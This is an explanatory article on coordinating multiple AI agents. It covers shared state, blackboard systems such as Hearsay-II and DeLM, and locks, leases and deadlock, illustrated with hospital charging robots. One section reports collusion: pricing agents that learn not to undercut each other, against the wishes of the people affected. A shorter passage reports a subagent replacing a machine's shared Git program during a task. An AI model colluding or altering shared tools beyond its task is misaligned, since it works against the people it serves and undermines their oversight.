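# Coordinating multiple AI agents: shared state and explicit rules versus emergent coordination

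## What is being chosen when agents must coordinate

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment. An agent here means a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out to pursue a goal. It might steer a warehouse vehicle, trade shares or write software. An LLM agent uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose its actions, and carries them out with tools such as a file editor or a web browser.

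Agents that share an environment interfere with one another, and designers handle this in two broad ways. They can give the agents a common data store, common forecasts and explicit rules about who may do what, or they can let the agents coordinate by reacting to one another. Engineers often call the first approach centralised and the second emergent. Each approach combines several decisions that a designer can make separately, so comparing the two rarely shows which decision made the difference.

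### Twenty robots and four docks

Suppose a hospital has twenty delivery robots and four charging docks. Each robot needs a 30-minute charge every three hours. In that time the fleet needs 20 charges, or ten dock-hours, which keeps an average of 3.33 docks busy. Four docks can supply 24 charges in three hours, so in theory there is room for every robot, with four slots left over.

Now suppose all twenty start work at 6:00 with full batteries. Each works until its battery runs low and then drives to a dock, which would be a good plan for a robot on its own. At 8:30 all twenty arrive together. Four plug in and the others queue. The last four wait two hours, until 10:30, and the average wait is one hour. If four robots had gone early at 6:30, four more at 7:00 and so on, none would have waited. The load and the hardware are the same on both mornings.

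Waiting is the mildest problem. Two robots can each see that dock 3 is free, set off at the same moment and meet in front of it. Two robots can also answer the same request to collect a blood sample. A robot waiting for a dock can block the lane that the docked robot needs to leave, and then each waits for the other until a person intervenes.

Much more capable agents have the same problem. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of programming tasks in which two developers each ask their own agent to change the same software. In one of their examples, the first developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization and the second wants an option for descending order. Each agent correctly rewrites the same line, but the two versions conflict. The researchers call such pairs contradictory, although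 they kept only pairs that have a joint solution. In what they call complementary pairs, the changes must share an interface. One agent might write a lookup function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 62% of the contradictory pairs and 86% of the complementary ones. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 16% and 57%, although each generally passed the tests for its own half. Telling an agent that a peer existed made no significant difference. Letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss, because they tended to raise the right subjects but read messages late, or to agree on a design and then not follow it.

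It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reports interference in 97% of the tasks it constructed around 12 helper functions in Django, a web framework. The paper also examined real, reviewed changes and found that unresolved clashes rarely survived, possibly because reviewers had caught them. It warns that the rates from its constructed tasks do not measure how common the problem is.

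### Coordination as the management of dependencies

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston, draws on computer science, economics and organisation theory to define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". The definition applies to both delivery robots and programmers' agents, though their problems look different. Coordination is needed only where activities depend on one another, and the kind of dependency suggests which remedies to consider.

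| Dependency | In the hospital | Ways to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Twenty robots need four docks | First come, first served; priority order; preassigned time slots; a manager's decision; bidding |
| Producer and consumer | The laboratory must pack a sample before a robot can carry it | Notification and tracking; a buffer stock; standard containers |
| Simultaneity | A nurse and a robot must be at the hatch together; two robots must not be in the narrow corridor together | Scheduling; synchronisation |
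| Task and subtask | Lunch for one ward takes six trips | Choosing the goal and dividing it into parts |

In a producer and consumer relation, the first activity must finish in time, its product must reach the second, and the second must be able to use it. The list that should have been a dictionary met the first two conditions but not the third. Simultaneity covers both activities that must happen at the same time and activities that must not. Malone and Crowston illustrate the second case with two processes that read the same bank balance, each add a deposit, and write back the result. The later write erases the earlier deposit. The two robots heading for dock 3 made the same error, because each acted on a reading that the other was about to make false.

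A designer can sometimes remove a dependency instead of managing it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent worked on a different one and the work went smoothly. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, effectively a single large task, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini then had an existing compiler handle a random majority of the kernel's files, leaving each agent to fix failures in a different set of remaining files, with no new way of communicating needed. Similarly, a hospital could buy robots with swappable batteries so that they don't have to share chargers.

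### Where information sits, who decides, and where the rules come from

For the dependencies that remain, the choice between "centralised" and "emergent" combines three questions. The first is whether information is held in shared state or scattered among the agents. Shared state is information about the task and the world that all agents can read and, under some rule, change. The second is who decides which agent does what. The third is whether a designer sets the rules beforehand or they arise in use. Six ways of running the four docks show how freely the answers can be combined.

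| Information | Decisions | Rules | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common board | Each robot | Designed | A robot books the next free slot on the board |
| Common board | Dispatcher | Designed | A dispatcher reads all battery levels from the board and assigns slots |
| Common board | Each robot | Arising in use | The board shows which docks are busy; robots learn when to come |
| Dispatcher's own records | Dispatcher | Designed | Each robot radios its battery level and gets a slot in reply |
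| Each robot's own memory | Each robot | Designed | Every robot carries a fixed timetable from the factory |
| Each robot's own memory | Each robot | Arising in use | Robots drive to the docks, queue, and form habits |

Working systems span the same range. Carlini's compiler team has shared state and no central authority. An agent claims a task by writing a small text file into a common folder, and if two agents claim the same task, the version-control software forces the second to choose another. An orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results, can have full authority over agents that have no shared state. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a research system in which a lead agent splits a query among subagents that search independently. If one subagent finds something that matters to another, the lead has to pass it on. Anthropic's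 *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that details often get lost after several such handoffs.

A designer can also keep the store fixed and change only who decides. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams whose members all work from one task list. The lead can assign the tasks, or a member that finishes one can claim the next.

The common advice about "shared state" needs careful reading because Anthropic uses the term for a pattern in which agents work through a common store without a coordinator. Anthropic calls this pattern's outcomes less predictable because they come from interactions between agents. That reason concerns the lack of a coordinator and rules, so it doesn't imply that a store is unpredictable when a dispatcher reads it, or when a control component decides which agent acts next, as in the older blackboard design.

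Giving agents more information can help a great deal even when their authority does not change. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) ran 32 equal agents on a common pool of tasks. With no coordination, 78% of completed work repeated something a teammate had already finished. Leases, which are locks that expire after a set time, stopped two agents from working on the same task at once, but the repeated share fell only to 64% because an agent could still take up a task that another had completed. Once the agents could also read which tasks were done, the share fell to zero. These agents were simple scripted programs working on abstract tasks, so the percentages will not transfer to real projects, and Sarkar built the tool being tested. Neither limitation undermines the explanation that leases fell short because a lock does not record that a task is finished.

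Giving a main agent authority over subagents does not always keep them from interfering with each other. Subagents designed without a common store may still share a machine. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) catalogues failures of coding agents under a main agent, including subagents that changed the same files at the same time. In one case, the main agent had assigned separate tasks in a shared environment, where a subagent replaced the machine's copy of Git, the version-control program, and later commands in the same run used the altered copy.

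The origin of the rules is the hardest of the three to identify, because most systems mix explicit rules with emergent coordination. Emergent coordination is orderly joint behaviour that arises from agents reacting to one another, without a plan or rule that specifies it. The queue at the docks produces some by accident. After the bad morning, the first four robots leave at 9:00 and next need power at 11:30, the second four at 12:00, and the last four at 13:30. Each group finds the docks empty. The robots have fallen into a rota that nobody wrote, after a total of twenty robot-hours of waiting. A dispatcher could have imposed an equally good rota at 6:00 without that waiting, provided it knew the battery levels and the length of a charge.

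On an ordinary afternoon, an observer could not tell the written rota from the accidental one. In software, too, designers usually write some rules and leave the rest open. Carlini fixed how agents claim tasks but let them choose which tasks to claim. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes an early system for building a web browser that matched Carlini's on the first two questions, with equal agents and a shared file of who was doing what. Agents held the lock on the file for too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them produced only as much as one to three would. Lin's agents all needed the same lock, whereas Carlini's claimed separate tasks in separate files and the version-control software settled ties. That probably explains much of the difference, though the models and the projects also differed.

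### Measuring predictability and adaptability

Advocates of designed coordination usually cite its predictability, and advocates of emergent coordination usually cite its adaptability. Testing these claims requires a way to measure each property.

Predictability is how closely an engineer can state in advance the joint outcome and its spread between runs. To measure it, the engineer fixes the conditions, runs the system many times and records an outcome such as the average wait per shift. The standard deviation measures the ordinary spread, and a high percentile, such as the wait that only one shift in twenty exceeds, shows how long waits get on the worst shifts. The engineer then compares both with what the design led the hospital to expect. Suppose one design averages six minutes and always falls between four and eight, while another averages five but reaches forty on one shift in twenty.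 A ward that schedules medicines around the robots may prefer the first, despite its longer average wait.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between the consistency of an agent's results, of the path it takes, and of the resources it uses. A group that always finishes the job but by a different route each time is harder to audit, and one with erratic resource use is harder to budget for. The meaning of "predictability" varies between papers. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) it refers to calibration, meaning whether a system is right when it is confident. Calibration describes a single system's confidence, so it is little help in predicting how twenty robots will behave together.

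Predictability is also of little use without a measure of quality, because results can be predictably bad. Robots that all start at 6:00 with full batteries and no rota will produce the same average wait of one hour every morning.

Adaptability is how little performance a system loses after a change and how soon it recovers. The change is usually a distribution shift, meaning that the system runs in conditions different from those it was designed or trained for. For example, a dock might break, a new wing might open, or an outbreak might double the number of deliveries. Performance after the change should be compared with the best achievable under the new conditions, since the old level may be out of reach. If one dock fails, the other three can supply at most 18 charges in three hours, so no method of coordination can provide the 20 that the fleet needs.

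B is the best achievable number of charges in each period after the change, and P is the number the system delivers. The loss is the sum of B − P over the periods, and the recovery time is how long the system takes to come within some margin of B, say 5%, and stay there. If B is 18 per three-hour period, and the robots manage 12 charges in the first period after the failure, 15 in the second, and 18 in each one after that, they lose 6 + 3 = 9 charges and recover after six hours. Measured against the old requirement of 20, they would seem never to recover.

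Finding B is easy for four docks but difficult for most real work. Mediratta and colleagues estimated a ceiling by giving one agent both requests. The model could solve many of the contradictory pairs when one agent had all the information, and far fewer when two agents had half each, which suggests that coordination was the difficulty. The estimate is conservative, since the single agent's score on those pairs rose from 62% to 98% when it had access to the tests.

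### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The robots discussed so far have all had the same objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies the failures of agent groups by whether the agents share an objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. The shared objective defines a best joint outcome, and the degree of miscoordination is the distance from it. Twenty robots with one owner, queueing at 8:30, are miscoordinating. Agents can each follow a good rule and still fail together. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two language models had to clear the way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained to pull over to the right, following US practice, and the other to the left, following Indian practice. They failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without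 this training failed in 2 of 40. A convention is one of several equally workable patterns, which agents follow because the others do. Neither model could learn the other's convention before acting, so the difficulty does not come from weak reasoning, although the experiment was small and used GPT-3.5, now a very old model.

Conflict arises when agents' objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome in such a setting that could be improved for some agent without making another worse off. Suppose two contractors each run ten robots and earn a fee per delivery. Each contractor gains by leaving a charged robot in its dock for ten extra minutes to hold the place for its next robot. If both do this, each charge occupies a dock for 40 minutes and the fleet needs 4.44 docks, but only four exist. Both contractors then deliver less than if neither had held a place.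 A better timetable will not fix this, because each contractor still has a reason to break it.

Collusion is cooperation that the people affected do not want. If the hospital asks the contractors' pricing agents to compete for each delivery, the agents may learn that neither needs to undercut the other. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Colluding agents could score very well on the previous section's measures, with steady outcomes and a quick return to high prices after any disturbance. Whether that counts as success depends on whose objective the measurement uses.

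Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. The coding results of late 2026 suggest that agents still need to get better at communicating.

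## Setting up a shared workspace: the blackboard architecture

Agents that communicate badly with one another may do better if they all write in the same place. A blackboard is a structured shared workspace where specialist agents add partial results and a control component decides which agent acts next. The name comes from the image of experts standing around a board, each adding a line when something already written there lets them contribute. The agents don't have to know about one another, as long as they can read the board. The design comes from speech recognition research in the 1970s, and developers have recently revived it for LLM agents.

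### One question through Hearsay-II

Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University developed between 1973 and 1976, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Speech is ambiguous at every stage. A stretch of sound might be "till" or "tell", for example, and the sound alone may not settle which. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes how the system kept competing guesses, or hypotheses, on a blackboard with levels for segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each hypothesis had a label, such as the word "Feldman", a start and end time within the recording, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Links connected it to the hypotheses that supported it.

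The specialists are programs called knowledge sources. One turns syllables into candidate words, another predicts which words the grammar allows next to a phrase, and a third compares those predictions with the sound. Each has a condition, which describes when it can contribute, and an action, which adds or changes hypotheses. Knowledge sources communicate only through the board and never call one another.

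Suppose the phrase "and Feldman" has just appeared there. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. A monitor detects the change and queues the condition program of each knowledge source that responds to new phrases.
2. The word predictor's condition program finds that the phrase qualifies. It adds the predictor's action to the queue, with a note of the hypothesis that triggered it and the kind of change to expect.
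3. The scheduler gives every waiting item a priority. It considers how credible and how long the triggering hypotheses are, and how they compare with the best ones already covering that part of the recording.
4. The item with the highest priority runs. When the predictor's turn comes, it lists 100 words that could precede "and Feldman".
5. That list is a change to the board, so the monitor queues the program that checks words against the sound. This program rejects 76 of the 100 and rates "Feigenbaum" highest of the rest, at 80.

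Erman and colleagues trace the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through 39 steps of this kind. The main ones were these:

| Step | Change on the board |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90 candidate words appear, including four of the six spoken |
| 6 | Four starting points appear: "are" (97), "and Feldman" (90), "eight" (85), "Shaw and Marvin" (75) |
| 11 | Of 292 words that could follow "are", 15 survive the sound check, led by "Reddy" (85) and "any" (65) |
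| 15 | Attempts to extend "eight" fail, and the system marks it rejected |
| 16 | "Feigenbaum" joins "and Feldman" |
| 25 | "Any" joins "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", which then merges with "are any" into a full sentence (85) |
| 26 | The system deactivates several dozen rivals that are unlikely to beat this sentence |
| 38 | The search finds nothing better and stops |

At step 11 the wrong word, "Reddy", had a much higher rating than the right one. The system recovered because it kept both words on the blackboard until evidence arrived from the other end of the sentence.

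In a small test of 23 sentences from one speaker, Hearsay-II, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, interpreted about 90% of the sentences correctly and got about 81% right word for word. In a separate experiment, the team compared the scheduler with a version that ran all triggered actions without ranking them. The unranked version made errors in 48% of sentences, compared with 29% with the scheduler, and took more than twice as much processing time.

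Ranking helped only where the ratings were reliable. The team first let the scheduler move freely among all levels, but this did harm at the level of sounds, syllables and single words, where the ratings were too inaccurate to guide the search. The final version therefore worked through those lower levels in a fixed order and chose its actions freely only above them.

### Harpy and the case for deciding in advance

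Harpy, another Carnegie-Mellon system, handled the same task without a blackboard. Before anyone spoke, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the rules for how words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes. This took 13 hours of computing. Each path through the network was a permitted sentence, and Harpy looked for the path that best matched the sound. It worked through the recording from start to finish, dropping any path that scored too far below the current best.

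On the same test data, Harpy misinterpreted 5% of sentences and Hearsay-II misinterpreted 9%, and Harpy used less than half the computation. Erman and colleagues suggest three reasons Harpy did better, only the first of which concerns the architecture. Harpy was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It also had better rules for the joins between words, which Hearsay-II could have adopted, and its developers had spent more time tuning it.

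The Hearsay-II team concluded that Harpy's approach was excellent for a constrained language with a simple structure, but expected that more complex kinds of knowledge would be hard to fit into its network. A blackboard suits problems for which nobody yet has an adequate procedure. It also makes experiments easier. Hearsay-II's first complete set of knowledge sources, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the team had a substantially different set running on the same framework.

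A timetable suits the hospital's charging docks better than a blackboard. The robots' charging needs are regular, so a planner can work out the slots once, and a blackboard with many specialist agents would only add overhead. A blackboard becomes more attractive when the answer depends on several kinds of uncertain information, such as how worn the batteries are, whether a lift is working and whether a ward will need urgent deliveries.

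### Five design decisions

A team that builds a board must first decide what agents may write on it. Hearsay-II accepted hypotheses in one format, so any knowledge source could use another's results. Attempts to put the knowledge sources' internal calculations on the board too either failed or made the system intolerably slow. LLM agents can write anything, so designers often impose a format. In *Towards Faithful Sentimental Image Captioning via Evidence-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents write typed, machine-readable messages and read only the fields they need, while the original inputs stay fixed. A hospital board could similarly have a field for each robot's battery level and the time of the reading.

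The second decision is who may revise an entry. In Hearsay-II, any knowledge source could modify an existing hypothesis. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a coding-agent system built around a shared log and a task queue. DeLM does not allow edits, so agents append corrections as new entries. Editing keeps a board short, but a log preserves the information agents had at each moment, which helps when investigating a failure. *AISAC* (2025) describes a scientific assistant that combines the two by keeping a permanent record of actions beside a workspace that agents can edit. An editable board also needs rules for simultaneous writes, such as the locks and version checks in the next section.

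A blackboard also needs a rule for contradictory entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code in which each entry carries its author, a time and a confidence score, and when entries conflict, the one with the higher score is kept. This settles conflicts immediately, but in the Hearsay-II example it would have discarded "any" in favour of "Reddy". Hearsay-II kept competing hypotheses on the blackboard and revised their ratings as new evidence arrived. In DeLM, an agent that finds a defect posts a failure entry stating the conditions in which it occurs. The entry stays open until an agent addresses it, and DeLM instructs agents to resolve any open failure that affects their work before they submit it.

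Something must also control the order of work. The simplest option is a fixed sequence, as in *AgentsCAD* (2026), where agents that check designs for 3D printing read and write one shared object in set phases. This makes the order predictable, but a phase with nothing to contribute can't be skipped. A scheduler can respond to what is on the board, but it needs trustworthy ratings or good judgement. Agents can also volunteer for work or claim tasks from a queue.

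The last decision is what to delete. Hearsay-II's word finder kept its weaker candidates in a private store and released more of them if the search stalled, so the blackboard never held every possibility. Discarding a hypothesis saves work but can lose the right answer, as the comparison with Harpy suggests. DeLM deletes nothing, but each time an agent reads the log, it gets only the entries added since its last visit and can look up older ones.

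### Requests, volunteers and a separate board for answers

In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to questions whose answers lie somewhere in a large collection of data files. The system first groups the files, using their names by default, and gives each group to a helper agent. The helper inspects some or all of its files in advance and notes how to process them. One more helper searches the web.

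A main agent receives the question and has up to ten actions to plan, reason, run code, ask for help or give its final program. When it needs data, it posts a request on the board without naming a recipient. The request might list likely column names and formats. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can help. If it can, it replies with the relevant files, the code to load them and the processing they need.

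Helpers post their replies to a second board that only the main agent can read. This keeps helpers from influencing one another, so one helper's mistaken claim to have the right file can't discourage another from offering the correct one. The main agent then decides which replies to use. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together their replies covered every file the question required.

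The team tested the design on three benchmarks: KramaBench, which already required agents to find their data, and versions of DSBench and DA-Code that the team adapted by pooling the files from many questions. They compared the design with three main baselines. One put all the files into a single model's prompt. Another used a search tool to retrieve the five most relevant files. The third had the same main agent and helpers, but the main agent assigned each task to a helper by name.

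Averaged over the benchmarks, the blackboard system scored between 13% and 57% higher than the best baseline, depending on the underlying model. These are relative gains on low scores. The 57% gain came from the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder, whose average rose from 5.0% to 7.9%. The average for Claude 4 Opus, the strongest of the four models, rose from 27.6% to 31.4%.

The comparison with named assignment is the most informative because it used the same helpers and changed only how the main agent reached them. A main agent that assigns work has to know what each helper holds, but if it posts a request instead, the helpers can judge that for themselves. In one case, the assigning agent used the wrong protein measurement from the wrong file and answered 74, while the blackboard version found the right files and gave the correct answer, 60. But the blackboard version also cost 1.8 times as much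 per question on a sample from KramaBench, so some of its advantage may come from having more helpers work on each request.

### LbMAS: agents that talk only through the board

Helpers in Salemi and colleagues' system cannot build on one another's answers. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents LbMAS, a system in which agents can. All LbMAS agents read the whole public board and write their messages back to it. They have no separate memories and cannot message one another directly.

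For each problem, the system creates experts in relevant subjects and adds them to a permanent group of agents. The planner proposes steps and breaks up complex problems. The critic points out errors and makes the agents that made them reconsider. The conflict-resolver looks for contradictory messages and names the agents that wrote them. Those agents can discuss the matter in a private area before each posts a new message. The cleaner removes useless or repetitive messages. The decider judges whether the board holds enough information to answer the question.

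The control unit is a language model. In each round, it reads the problem and the board and chooses which agents will act. Easy problems can end after one round. If the decider has given no answer after four rounds, every agent proposes an answer and the system picks the one most similar to the others.

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using two open models from 2024, Qwen and the weaker Llama. It averaged 81.7%, slightly more than the best rival group of agents (80.6%) and a single Qwen model told to reason step by step (80.1%). On the harder mathematics benchmark, the single model scored 76.4% and the group 72.8%. The group's agents used Qwen or Llama at random. When they all used Qwen, the group scored 78.6%.

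Removing the control unit from LbMAS, so that each agent decided for itself whether to respond, changed accuracy by about half a percentage point or less on the three benchmarks tested, but multiplied token use by between 2.9 and 4.5. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for, so scheduling mainly saved money in LbMAS, whereas good scheduling in Hearsay-II had improved both accuracy and speed. This is perhaps because capable language models can ignore an unhelpful message more easily than Hearsay-II could recover from a bad guess.

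### Clutter and false entries

Each entry adds to the cost of running the agents that read it. With four agents running on GPT-6 Astra, reading DeLM's shared log took up 15% to 18% of the total cost, roughly double the share with two agents, even though entries were short and kept attached files separate. With Claude Opus 5.5, the share was below 4%. Clutter may also hurt accuracy. When Han and Zhang had the cleaner mark redundant messages instead of removing them, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Differences this small could be due to chance, but scores fell on all three.

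A stale entry was true when an agent wrote it but no longer is. A robot that reads "dock 3 free" two minutes late may cross the building to find the dock occupied. A timestamp on each entry lets readers judge its age, and an expiry time ensures that it is removed if no agent renews it. In software work, files are revised so often that agents have to keep checking for new versions. Mao and colleagues found that in 80% of the agent runs they analysed, the agent imported a newer version of a file it had already taken from another agent.

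False entries are harder to deal with because they may look as good as true ones. On ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, accuracy was three to four points lower with four DeLM agents than with two. Mao and colleagues attribute this to agents building less of each solution themselves, which makes integration errors more likely and lets one defective component enter several solutions. The drop is within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for that explanation. Salemi and colleagues use a separate answer board, which limits the spread of errors between helpers but also prevents them from correcting one another. A later section covers how to detect and contain false entries.

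### When the controller holds everyone up

A central scheduler can rank twenty robots in a fraction of a second, but when the controller is a language model that must read long reports and write instructions, the other agents may have to wait. Mao and colleagues timed an orchestrator and its subagents on one task, building a simulated games console. The orchestrator spent 73% of its time waiting for delegated work, and all the agents together spent 44% of their time waiting. Four DeLM agents on the same task spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster.

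DeLM has no controller, so it isn't a blackboard in the full sense. Agents claim tasks from a queue, where the first to claim a task gets it, and each agent can see what the others are working on. On the ten Terminal-Bench tasks, two such agents using Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93%, compared with 82% for a single agent, and took half the time. When the agents couldn't see each other's current work, two were slower than one because they took on overlapping tasks. When the researchers replaced the shared log with direct messages, two agents were barely faster than one.

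This seems to conflict with the LbMAS result, where removing the controller made the system more expensive to run. The results probably differ because DeLM replaced the controller with explicit rules for claiming tasks and a record of every claim. LbMAS agents without a control unit had no way to divide the work, so many of them responded to the same messages. The ten tasks were also chosen for being long, which gives agents more work to divide and more time to lose by waiting.

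### Knowledge that never reaches the board

A blackboard holds only what agents post, and an agent may not realise that something it knows is important. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong choice and the facts that individuals hold separately favour the right one.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses the example of a town that must evacuate. All four agents know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a huge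 fire is blocking the truck. None of these four facts looks decisive alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the town should go to North Hill by road.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, in settings such as hiring, investment and buying property. Across 400 episodes per model, groups using the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed mainly at sharing the facts and giving them enough weight.

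These agents pooled their facts by discussion, so the experiment does not measure how well a blackboard would have done. Li and colleagues tested remedies closer to a blackboard, on 18 tasks with two older models. In ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 groups answered correctly 4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups 17%. Adding a secretary that summarised each round raised accuracy to 24% and 71%. Making every agent disclose all its facts in the first round raised it to 93% and 98%. The secretary probably helped less because a summary can only include facts that an agent has already mentioned.

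This is a reason to give a board fields that agents must fill in before any of them proposes an answer. If robots report their battery levels only when they want a dock, a scheduler that gets one report has to guess the levels of the other nineteen. Agents can easily post everything they know when each has only a few facts, as in these tests, but an agent that has read thousands of files would post too much for the others to use. Requests like those in Salemi and colleagues' system narrow the search, but only if the requesting agent knows what to ask for. In the evacuation example, three of the four agents had no reason to ask about a dam.

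## Preventing interference: locks, version checks and divided ownership

Even if every agent posts what it knows, two agents can read the same accurate entry and interfere with each other's work. Suppose robots 7 and 12 both need a charge and check the hospital's board.

| Time | Robot 7 | Robot 12 | Board entry for dock 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30:00 | Reads the entry | | Free |
| 8:30:01 | | Reads the entry | Free |
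| 8:30:02 | Writes its booking | | Booked by 7 |
| 8:30:03 | | Writes its booking | Booked by 12 |

The second write erased the first, which database engineers call a lost update. Robot 7 had no sign that anything had gone wrong, so it drove to dock 3 and found robot 12 there. If robot 12 had read the board two seconds later, it would have chosen another dock. The problem is the gap between reading and writing. A designer can keep other agents out during that gap, have the system check at the moment of writing whether anything has changed, or divide the work so that no two agents write to the same entry.

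### What a lock must guarantee

Mutual exclusion is the guarantee that at most one agent at a time uses a given resource. In *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control*, Dijkstra (1965) described computers that each repeat a cycle of work. One part of the cycle, the critical section, must never run on two computers at once. For the robots, the critical section is reading the entry and writing the booking.

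Dijkstra added four requirements. The solution must not give any computer a fixed priority, and it must work whatever the computers' relative speeds. A computer that stops outside its critical section must not block the others. The computers must not be able to postpone forever the decision of which goes first, like two people at a door who keep saying "After you".

These rules ensure that some waiting computer gets in, but not that each one eventually does. Lamport (2021), in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, calls the stronger property starvation freedom and notes that Dijkstra's algorithm lacks it, so one process can go through its critical section repeatedly while another waits forever. Designers now usually want exclusion, progress and freedom from starvation. A booking system that allowed starvation could keep all four docks busy while robot 12's battery runs out.

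Exclusion alone is fairly easy. Each robot has a flag that the others can see. It raises its flag, checks the other flags, and goes ahead only if they are all down. Two robots can't both get through, because whichever raised its flag second will see the first one's flag. But if both raise their flags before either checks, both wait forever. Dijkstra's algorithm breaks the tie with a shared variable that records whose turn it is.

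Programmers rarely write such algorithms today. Instead, they use a lock, a marker that an agent must acquire before using a resource and release afterwards. A basic lock lets in one waiting agent but doesn't specify which, so preventing starvation requires another rule, such as a queue.

### One lock manager, or none

The simplest arrangement is a central manager. Each use of a lock takes three messages: the robot requests the lock, the manager grants it when it is free, and the robot releases it when finished. If the manager serves requests in order of arrival and every holder releases the lock, every robot that requests it eventually gets it. But if the manager fails, no robot can book a dock.

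Ricart and Agrawala, in *An Optimal Algorithm for Mutual Exclusion in Computer Networks* (1981), do without a manager or any shared memory. Applied to the robots, their method works as follows:

1. A robot that wants the lock sends a request to all the others, with a sequence number higher than any it has received.
2. A robot that neither holds nor wants the lock replies at once. The current holder delays its reply until it has finished. A robot that is also waiting replies at once if the other request has the lower number, and otherwise delays its reply. Robot numbers settle ties.
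3. The requesting robot takes the lock when all the others have replied. When it has finished, it sends the replies it delayed.

With N robots, this takes 2(N − 1) messages per use, or 38 for the fleet of twenty. Ricart and Agrawala show that no method can use fewer if all nodes play the same part and work in parallel. The sequence numbers also make access first-come, first-served. However, the basic version has twenty points of failure, whereas the central manager was only one. Each robot needs a reply from every other robot, so a single silent robot stops the whole fleet.

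### When the holder goes silent

A robot can also fail while it holds the lock. A lease handles this by expiring unless its holder renews it. But this creates a new risk, because a holder that was only slow may resume work after its lease has expired, as if it still held the lease.

The usual protection is a token number that rises with every lease. Suppose robot 7 takes a one-minute lease on the entry for dock 3, receives token 41, and then loses its wireless connection for two minutes. The lease expires, and robot 12 takes a new one with token 42 and writes its booking. When robot 7 reconnects, it sends its own booking with token 41. The board has already accepted a write with token 42, so it rejects any write with a lower number.

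The token protects a resource only if that resource checks it. If robot 7 had already set off for the dock, a refusal by the board would not stop it from plugging in, so the dock itself would have to read the token before switching on the power. The length of the lease is also a compromise, because a short lease may run out while a healthy robot is still working, and a long one leaves a dock idle after a robot breaks down.

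### Checking versions instead of locking

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks and rejects a write if the data has changed since the writer read it. For example, both robots might read the entry for dock 3 when it is at version 17. Robot 7 sends its booking on the condition that the version is still 17, and the board accepts it and updates the entry to version 18. Robot 12 then sends a booking with the same condition. The board rejects it, so Robot 12 reads the board again and picks another dock.

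The board must check the version and write the booking in one indivisible step, which still excludes other agents, but only for milliseconds. If an agent's decision depended on several entries, the board must check all of them, including those the agent only read. The method suits cases where conflicts are rare and starting again takes little work. It does not prevent starvation by itself, since a slow agent can repeatedly have to start again because faster ones write first.

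### Deadlock

Agents that need more than one lock can block one another permanently. Suppose robot 7 is in a lift and needs the narrow corridor outside, while robot 12 is in the corridor and needs the lift. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani showed in 1971 that a deadlock like this requires four conditions at once, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Condition | At the lift | One way to remove it |
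|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | The lift and the corridor each have room for one robot | Widen the corridor |
| Hold and wait | Each robot keeps its place while it waits for the other's | Make robots reserve both places before they enter either |
| No preemption | Nobody can make a robot give up its place | Let a dispatcher order robot 12 to back out |
| Circular wait | Robot 7 waits for robot 12, which waits for robot 7 | Make every robot reserve the corridor before the lift |

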